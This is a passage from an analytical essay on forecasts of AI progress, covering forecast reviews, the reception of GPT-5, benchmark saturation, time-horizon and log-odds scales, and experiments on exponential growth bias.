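| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were already higher than most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

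Three of Todd's formal forecasts had outcomes within his stated ranges, and in the two that missed, he predicted much slower progress than occurred. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

Todd gives two main explanations for the forecasting errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20, not 10 to 12. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

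In March 2025, Todd argued that AI would keep improving through 2028 without a conceptual breakthrough, because four existing sources of progress would continue: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and software that lets them act as agents. He still underestimated how much progress there would be.

In contrast, Todd's mathematics forecast put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027 at 7 percent, partly because of an expected gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". The forecast was mistaken about what improved systems can do, and it involved a belief that ideas are special. But that belief was about ideas an AI system would have to produce, so it is little evidence of how Todd judged systems that people had built without new ideas.

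Todd's review is good evidence that forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were mostly too low, but it covers only 18 months and contains few independent tests. Several of the most striking misses were in mathematics, and a single acceleration could have caused most of the others. Forecasters who expected the old trend to continue would all have guessed too low, even if they had no general bias against gradual gains.

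### When forecasters were about right

A different group of forecasters did much better over an overlapping period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the survey forecasts of 421 people for that year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
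|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 where it had them, though some early respondents did not have those results when they answered. The revenue forecasts were too low by nearly half. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error, but revenue also grew 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

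They predicted a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd forecast 32 percent, even though he made his forecast later and for a date a year further off, and most of the panel went lower. Because the same improvement surprised the panel but not the other group, the lack of a breakthrough can't by itself explain the panel's error, though it may explain why some people are more prone to such errors than others.

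The survey group did less well in forecasting danger. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast mainly to doubts that a model could give real help to people without expertise. Those doubts seem to have been mistaken, though one outcome can't show that the 30 percent estimate was wrong.

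### Forecasts that expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI might become superintelligent within about three years. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, raised their estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026, when they had more data.

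The average depends on the method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping similar ones, gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent for 2025, though Lifland and Kokotajlo trust that version less. The average also hides large differences between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion some four months late, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended model and 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

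*AI 2027* may have overestimated how much the largest training runs would grow. Lifland and Kokotajlo think that by early 2026 no leading company had completed a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they are very unsure because companies disclose so little. The scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix software, a skill that developers were constantly refining.

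As Todd points out, *AI 2027* showed the course its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Readers who treated it as the median would have expected progress that was too fast, but they would still have come closer on several measures than readers who relied on the superforecasters.

The leaders of AI companies also expected progress too soon. Murphy and colleagues report that nearly all LEAP forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly off, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That error is small for someone planning the next year, but if the same ratio held for longer forecasts, an event promised in three years could take nine.

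Older overestimates were larger. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists a decade later. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none.

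In both cases, the forecaster saw fast progress on part of a job and expected a system to do the whole job soon afterwards. Reading a scan is only part of a radiologist's work. A car that drives well on most roads still has to handle rare situations, and its maker has to convince regulators that it can. These two forecasts show that people sometimes give incremental progress far too much weight, but they don't show how often this happens, because they are famous for being confident and wrong.

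Forecasts of practical use can also be too low. Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated AI revenue. Revenue can grow quickly when AI helps with many tasks, but replacing a driver or a doctor requires AI to do nearly all of their tasks reliably. Forecasts might therefore be too low on one measure and too high on another in the same year.

### Were the errors larger where progress came from scale?

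Only a few forecasts have errors that can be sorted by cause, and they show no consistent pattern. The superforecasters of 2022 were further off on spending than on methods. Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated progress in methods, a category that includes both new ideas and refinements. *AI 2027* probably overestimated the size of training runs. Many of the underestimates in Todd's review concern the period after 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and these models plausibly count as a new idea.

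The reasons people gave in the 2025 survey are no clearer. According to Epoch AI, some who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, so they may have given a new method too much credit. Others counted on refinement, noting that developers were tuning their models to that benchmark. The median forecast was too high, but we can't tell from the scores which argument misled people more.

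Forecasts that are too low on average therefore support the claim that people underestimate the rate of progress, at least for benchmarks between 2021 and 2026. They do not show that people discount progress because it lacks a conceptual breakthrough. A contest could come closer to testing that if, instead of giving one number, forecasters separately predicted how much training compute the leading model would use in a year and how much less compute a fixed level of performance would take by then.

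Suppose forecasters expect compute to grow fourfold and the efficiency of methods twofold, so that effective compute grows eightfold. If compute instead grows fivefold and efficiency fourfold, effective compute grows 20-fold and the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5. Compute contributes a factor of 1.25 to the error and efficiency a factor of 2, or about a quarter and three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

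Efficiency gains would still include both breakthroughs and refinements. To separate them, the organisers would have to define a breakthrough beforehand and have judges classify each advance without seeing the forecasts. They could also ask forecasters, for example, what a given model would score with ten times the compute and the same method, and what it would score with the original compute and a named new method. A laboratory would then train both models. If forecasters discount scale, they should underestimate the larger model by more than the one with the new method when both improve by the same amount. The contest would need many such pairs, because one surprising model could decide the result of a small contest.

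Researchers could attempt an easier version with LEAP's existing records. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words in which panellists explained their forecasts. Coders who did not know the outcomes could mark which panellists thought that further progress required a new idea, then compare their errors with those of the other panellists on the same questions. If the first group underestimated progress more, that would suggest that their belief contributes to the error, although people who hold it may be more sceptical of AI for other reasons.

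## Why can steady improvement look like a standstill?

People also misjudge progress that has already happened, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with human judgement. The way researchers measure a result, or a company presents it, can make a large gain look small. The reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 is a well-documented case.

### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. *New Scientist* reported that its "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", *The New Yorker* asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely, collects these headlines and argues against them. It notes that the *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, on the growing interest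 in applications but left out his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper later updated the article.

Two days after the release, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The timing suggests a connection to the disappointment, but Sacks may have held that view already.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take*, acknowledged "good progress on many fronts" but called GPT-5 "still part of the pack, not a giant leap forward". Grok 4, from the rival company xAI, scored higher on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI left that comparison out of its presentation. Marcus also thought artificial general intelligence by 2027 looked increasingly unlikely.

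Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 instead of with its rivals, using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. According to Obsolete, the horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5.

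The second jump is smaller, but it also took less time, so progress on this measure had not slowed. The horizon grew 36-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is 5.2 doublings, or one about every 6.6 months. In the second jump it grew 25-fold in 29 months, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months.

Epoch AI calls its comparison method naive and says that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists. Besides time horizons, it looked at benchmarks that were widely cited in each period and that the earlier model had struggled with, which favours large gains. It reported those gains in percentage points, but noted that going from 90 to 95 percent is arguably harder than going from 50 to 55.

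Marcus and Epoch AI can both be right, because GPT-5 was only slightly better than the other leading models of that summer but far better than GPT-4. It was a mistake to treat its small lead over those other models as evidence that progress had slowed.

### Equal steps that look unequal

A benchmark score can't pass 100 percent, so it can't keep rising by the same number of points. Log-odds have no such limit. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50 percent has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A score of 80 percent has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, and a score of 20 percent has log-odds of −1.39.

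Suppose that a model scores 2 percent and that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, the rate Mertens and colleagues estimated for MMLU-Pro. The model starts at ln(0.02 / 0.98), or −3.89. Ten times the compute raises this to −3.10, and converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^3.10), or about 4 percent. Continuing in the same way gives this table:

| Training compute | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
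|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | −3.89 | 2% | – |
| 10 times | −3.10 | 4% | 2 |
| 100 times | −2.31 | 9% | 5 |
| 1,000 times | −1.52 | 18% | 9 |
| 10,000 times | −0.73 | 32% | 14 |
| 100,000 times | 0.06 | 51% | 19 |
| 1 million times | 0.85 | 70% | 19 |
| 10 million times | 1.64 | 84% | 14 |
| 100 million times | 2.43 | 92% | 8 |
| 1 billion times | 3.22 | 96% | 4 |
| 10 billion times | 4.01 | 98% | 2 |

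Each row adds the same amount of log-odds, but the gain in points grows from 2 to 19 and then shrinks back to 2. Someone who saw only the first three rows might conclude that more compute hardly helps, and someone who saw only the last three might think the method had reached its limit. If compute grows fivefold a year, each row takes about 17 months, so the rise from 2 to 9 percent would take almost three years.

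Log-odds also explain Epoch AI's remark about high scores. Going from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90 to 95 adds 0.75, almost four times as much.

### When a test runs out of room

The *New Scientist* article said that on many benchmarks GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked for examples, the reporter named MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and HumanEval, a programming test. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0 percent, GPT-4 67 percent and GPT-5 93.4 percent. GPT-5 could not gain another 67 points because only 33 were left, but it made a fifth as many mistakes as GPT-4.

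MMLU scores had even less room to rise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent without cheating. Converting the scores to log-odds does not correct for this lower ceiling, because the conversion treats 100 percent as reachable. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

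Researchers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, on which scores start near the bottom again. Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4 percent. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7 percent. Someone who follows headline scores therefore sees them level off on one test and start low on the next, as they did in speech recognition in the 1990s. Replacing benchmarks also makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Obsolete found a GPT-4 result for only one of eight benchmarks in common use in 2025, and that result came from a later version of the model.

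The choice of test can exaggerate progress too. To show GPT-5's progress, Obsolete cites SWE-bench Verified, on which a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fixed 2.8 percent of the software problems and GPT-5 fixed 65 percent. The test's difficulty happens to lie between the two models' abilities, where scores rise fastest. HumanEval also tests programming, but it makes GPT-5 look like a modest step rather than a huge one.

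### Many small releases and one big name

People tend to compare a new model with the best one already available. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes with 1 hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record holder. That gain is only 25 percent, but it belongs to the same trend as the 25-fold gain over GPT-4.

The more often companies release models, the smaller each step becomes. If time horizons double every six months and someone sets a new record every month, each record is only about 12 percent longer than the last. A gain that small is hard to detect. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gives GPT-5's horizon an uncertainty range of 1 to 4.5 hours, which includes the horizons of Grok 4 and OpenAI's earlier o3. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that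 progress had "felt slowed for a while" for this reason, though the overall trend was still very positive.

The timing of GPT-4's release made its improvement look more sudden than it was. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 with GPT-3.5, which relied on technology nearly a year old, although OpenAI already had something much better. When the public received GPT-4 a few months later, the time horizon of the models available to them rose about eightfold, from 36 seconds to 5 minutes, in one step and in far less time than the work had taken. Competitors then began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them, so nobody could save up several improvements and present them together.

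The name GPT-5 raised expectations further, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a large advance. Wildeford says the version numbers up to GPT-4.5 also roughly tracked scale, with each half step meaning about ten times the effective compute. Understanding AI argues that people should think of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as the model they had expected to be GPT-5. It was much larger than GPT-4, but its results were so disappointing that OpenAI gave it a lesser name. OpenAI then used the name GPT-5 for a system that combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model and chose between them for each question.

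According to both Understanding AI and Wildeford, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, deserved the name GPT-5 more than the model that received it. Lee gives o1 a time horizon of 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, the public would have seen a tenfold jump in late 2024 and a modest update the following August. The headlines would probably have been different, even with the same models and release dates.

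Forecasts based on the trend were about right. Wildeford had extrapolated from earlier results to predict a horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90 percent range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. He concluded that the release gave no reason to expect slower or faster progress.

### Gains that ordinary users never see

Some improvements affect only work that few people do. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Garrison Lovely, *TIME*, January 2025) describes a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. In June 2023, the best model did barely better than guessing on the hardest of them. By September 2024, o1 had outscored experts in the relevant fields, and o3 scored higher still that December. The top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4 percent to about 72 percent in about a year.

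Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails would notice none of this, but would still notice when it invented a fact or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Wildeford makes a related point about LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. Most visitors ask questions that all the leading models can answer well, so their votes can't distinguish a good model from a great one.

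Lovely also missed the change at first, writing in June 2024 that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4. Lovely later admitted the mistake in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), which also reports that most big news sites did not mention o3 when OpenAI announced it on December 20, 2024. The next day, several leading publications ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. These stories had some basis, since OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had said that simply scaling up models no longer brought proportional gains.

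The press's muted response to o3 is weak evidence about public perception, because OpenAI had announced the model but not released it. But it does suggest that a lack of new ideas isn't the only reason progress goes unnoticed. François Chollet, a creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks and by reputation a sceptic of scaling, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough", yet it drew far less attention than GPT-4, whose gains came largely from scale.

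Small steps and frequent releases probably hide gradual progress more than other kinds, since there is no single moment to report. Saturation and specialisation can hide progress of any kind.

### The year after GPT-5

METR's estimates of AI time horizons doubled twice between August 2025 and February 2026, from about 3 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the same updated set of tasks. At the start of that period, Understanding AI had suggested that reasoning models might be reaching diminishing returns, since there had been no big jump for six months.

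In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she thought her software engineering forecasts looked much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes the reaction to METR's latest results as going "from feverish to panicked".

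The panic was based on a poor measurement. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Unlike scores on an ordinary test such as MMLU, which bunch together near the maximum as the test saturates, a time horizon becomes very uncertain when the model fails too few tasks. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

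Better evidence came later in the year, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, even the low end of the range means faster progress than in the period that included GPT-5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) based that conclusion on METR's tests of public models.

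The headlines about a slowdown were therefore wrong. Marcus accurately described GPT-5 as one strong model among several, and it is too early to tell whether his doubt about 2027 was justified.

### Which scale should a chart use?

The case for steady progress after GPT-4 relies on log-odds and time horizons, and a critic can object that these scales were chosen because they make the progress look good. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on each task, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

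log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero.

GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Those lengths are 2.45 doublings apart, and the log-odds of success differ by 1.39, so β, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is about 0.56. An eight-hour task is 1.8 doublings longer than 137 minutes, so its log-odds are about −1.02, and GPT-5 has roughly a 26 percent chance of completing it.

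The formula also shows that the same improvement can look very different depending on how it is plotted. If β stays the same from one model to the next, every doubling of the time horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds on every task. The time horizon therefore grows exponentially when the log-odds rise in a straight line. Progress seems to accelerate when plotted in hours, looks steady when plotted in log-odds, and eventually seems to stop when plotted as a percentage on one fixed test.

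Each of these charts can mislead. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was larger than all earlier progress in AI, which few people would believe of a routine update. A logarithmic axis shows that step as a little over one doubling. But it also gives the step from 2 to 4 seconds as much height as the step from 2 to 4 hours, so it can make trivial early gains look important. Lee calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could, and rightly puts the word in quotation marks, because a task that takes 5,400 times as long is harder by an unknown amount.

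Nguyen and Fithian found direct evidence that the time scale is uneven. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

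This finding weakens the case for GPT-5. More than half of the doublings between GPT-4's 5-minute horizon and GPT-5's 137-minute horizon fall in the flat stretch, and only 2.2 lie above it. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, about 3.7 doublings lie below it. Counting only the doublings where difficulty clearly rises, GPT-5 was roughly 60 percent as large a step as GPT-4, which is closer to what *New Scientist* reported. The calculation is rough, because Nguyen and Fithian's method also changes the horizons. Whether progress had slowed by August 2025 therefore depends on the scale used, but it had not stopped on any of the scales.

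Other checks suggest that the overall growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days.

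A more serious objection is that the tasks don't resemble real work. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

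A constant 33-fold gap would not affect the growth rate. The gap equals roughly five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would trail the chart by about 20 months. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, the chart overstates both the level of useful ability and how fast it is growing. Four months at one company is too short to establish this.

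METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. These results are a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that an employer can hand over to a model. But a pass mark is a coarse measure, because a model could go from useless to almost good enough and still fail.

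## What do experiments show about how people judge gradual change?

Psychologists have found that people misjudge gradual change even when they can see all the figures. Nearly all of this research concerns subjects other than AI, such as pollution, loans, epidemics, weather and musicians. No known experiment has tested these effects on judgements of AI progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) both suggest that people misjudge AI because they expect change to follow a straight line, and both cite the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity can't understand the exponential function.

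### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as the compute used for leading language models has roughly done since 2020. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the example of a drop of water that is placed in Wembley Stadium and doubles every minute. The water fills the stadium after 46 minutes, but after 40 minutes it takes up less than 2 percent of the space.

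Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people five years of figures, such as a pollution index, and asked for an intuitive estimate of the value five years later. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

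A simple model describes the answers well, according to Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the quantity really multiplies by e^b in each period, people answer as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α measures their general willingness to name large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw a list of numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would predict 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400. With a graph the prediction would be about 180.

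A person with a β of 0.20 expects five periods of growth to have the effect of one. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 3,125-fold in five years, but this person would expect only fivefold growth. Professional forecasters are unlikely to make this error because they can calculate the growth. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, compounded her growth rates correctly in her forecast of transformative AI, but the rates were probably too low, which exponential growth bias can't explain.

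Showing people more data points can make their estimates of exponential growth worse. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers asked 128 psychology students to extrapolate series that showed the same rise, for instance from 3 to 148, in three, five or seven numbers. Answers from students who saw seven numbers were about a third as large as answers from those who saw three, and even the higher answers were far too low. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this effect because they thought people judge growth from a few early differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same rise is divided into more steps.

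This result has a parallel in AI, where companies now release many models that each improve slightly on the last. But the students had only 20 seconds per problem and no chance to calculate, while people who follow AI can look back at older models.

The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people estimated the total they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20 percent, but the true annual rate is about 35 percent, because the borrower owes less of the $1,000 each month. Households that underestimated the rate by more also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households. This is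 a correlation, so the bias may not have caused the borrowing.

### Judging the spread of COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers test how people predict real exponential growth. For *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar recruited people in 43 countries in March 2020 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants saw three weeks of case numbers from an unnamed country and predicted the next two weeks, with a bonus for accuracy. In the later phase of the outbreaks, the median prediction for the fifth week was 18,000 cases, while the actual average was about 56,000. The predictions curved upwards, but not nearly enough. Participants from countries that already had large outbreaks made predictions closer to a straight line than those from countries with few cases, so living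 through rapid growth did not seem to help.

People also misjudged past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the country's coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which suggests that politics or news sources affected the estimates, in addition to any general difficulty with exponential growth.

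*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey from April 2020 in which 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 other people forecast four statistics about the pandemic for the end of the year. Each person also gave ranges that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the result. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate laypeople, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. If their ranges had been right 75 percent of the time, they would have contained three of the four results on average, but they contained 1.8. Forecasts at that point depended on lockdowns and public behaviour as much as on arithmetic, so exponential growth bias may explain only a little of the experts' error.

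### Attempts to correct the error

Warning people about exponential growth has had mixed results. Special instructions did not improve estimates in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments. In a second study by Lammers and colleagues, participants' estimates improved somewhat after they read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget the virus speeds up.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 people in Switzerland, nearly all university students. Most underestimated fast growth, and at the end of the study most said they thought the other participants had underestimated it. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found in a laboratory experiment that people overrated their ability to answer questions about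 exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet, so they may also be slow to seek help.

Changing how the figures are presented has worked better. Schonger and Sele told one group that an outbreak of 974 cases was growing by 26 percent a day and another that it was doubling every three days, which is practically the same rate. Both groups estimated the number of cases 30 days later, which would be about a million. The median estimate was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and the share of people who answered too low fell from 90 to 67 percent. With slower growth, the group given doubling times came close to the correct answer.

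Breaking the calculation into steps also helps. In a third study, Lammers and colleagues asked people to predict cases 15 days ahead, and had some of them first write down estimates at three-day intervals. Those people's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the other group's. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this study with German political science students and found that the estimates made in steps were 2.4 times as high. They also suspected that 10 to 15 percent of participants in the original study had answered carelessly and pushed the averages up.

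The two studies differ on whether better estimates change opinions. The American participants who worked in steps became more supportive of social distancing. The German students became more supportive of contact restrictions, but there was no significant effect on their support for closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. With only 124 students in the analysis, the study could easily have missed small effects. Still, correcting people's sense of how fast something is growing may not change how much they think it matters.

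People judge exponential growth better when it is presented in certain ways. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers graphs of an imaginary outbreak. Estimates were lowest when the researchers drew early growth on an ordinary axis that left room for a much larger outbreak. With a logarithmic axis, on which steady exponential growth forms a straight line, estimates were close to correct at a growth rate of about 31 percent a day but still too low at faster rates. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and also found smaller errors with a logarithmic axis, as well as with a smooth curve in place of scattered data points. Banerjee and colleagues got better predictions by showing people the raw numbers instead of a graph.

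Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series so that growth appeared as decline. For example, a rising price level can be reported as a fall in how many litres of petrol a dollar buys. When they gave 35 students falling series, the median β rose from about 0.2 to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. AI researchers already describe better methods this way when they report how much less compute a fixed level of performance needs.

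Specialists in AI also commonly use doubling times and logarithmic charts, so they already have most of the aids that worked in these experiments. If they still underestimate progress, exponential growth bias is probably not the main reason. The bias more plausibly explains underestimates by members of the public who hear only a growth rate or see a chart with a linear axis.

Specialists may still underrate the effect of a change in the growth rate. Schonger and Sele asked people how many cases a country would avoid by slowing growth from 26 to 9 percent a day. The correct answer is about 985,000 of the million cases expected at the faster rate, and people's answers were too low. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, an earlier article on the same experiment, found that most people who got this question first gave a number smaller than the difference between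 their own predictions for fast and slow growth. In AI, the same mistake would make the dispute over how fast methods improve each year seem minor, although small differences in the rate compound into large differences over time.

### Trend damping

People also tend to underestimate trends that do not accelerate. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors Affecting Judgmental Forecasts and Confidence Intervals*, had business students forecast sales from past figures. Their forecasts were too low when sales had been rising and too high when sales had been falling. Psychologists call this trend damping because the forecast is flatter than the trend.

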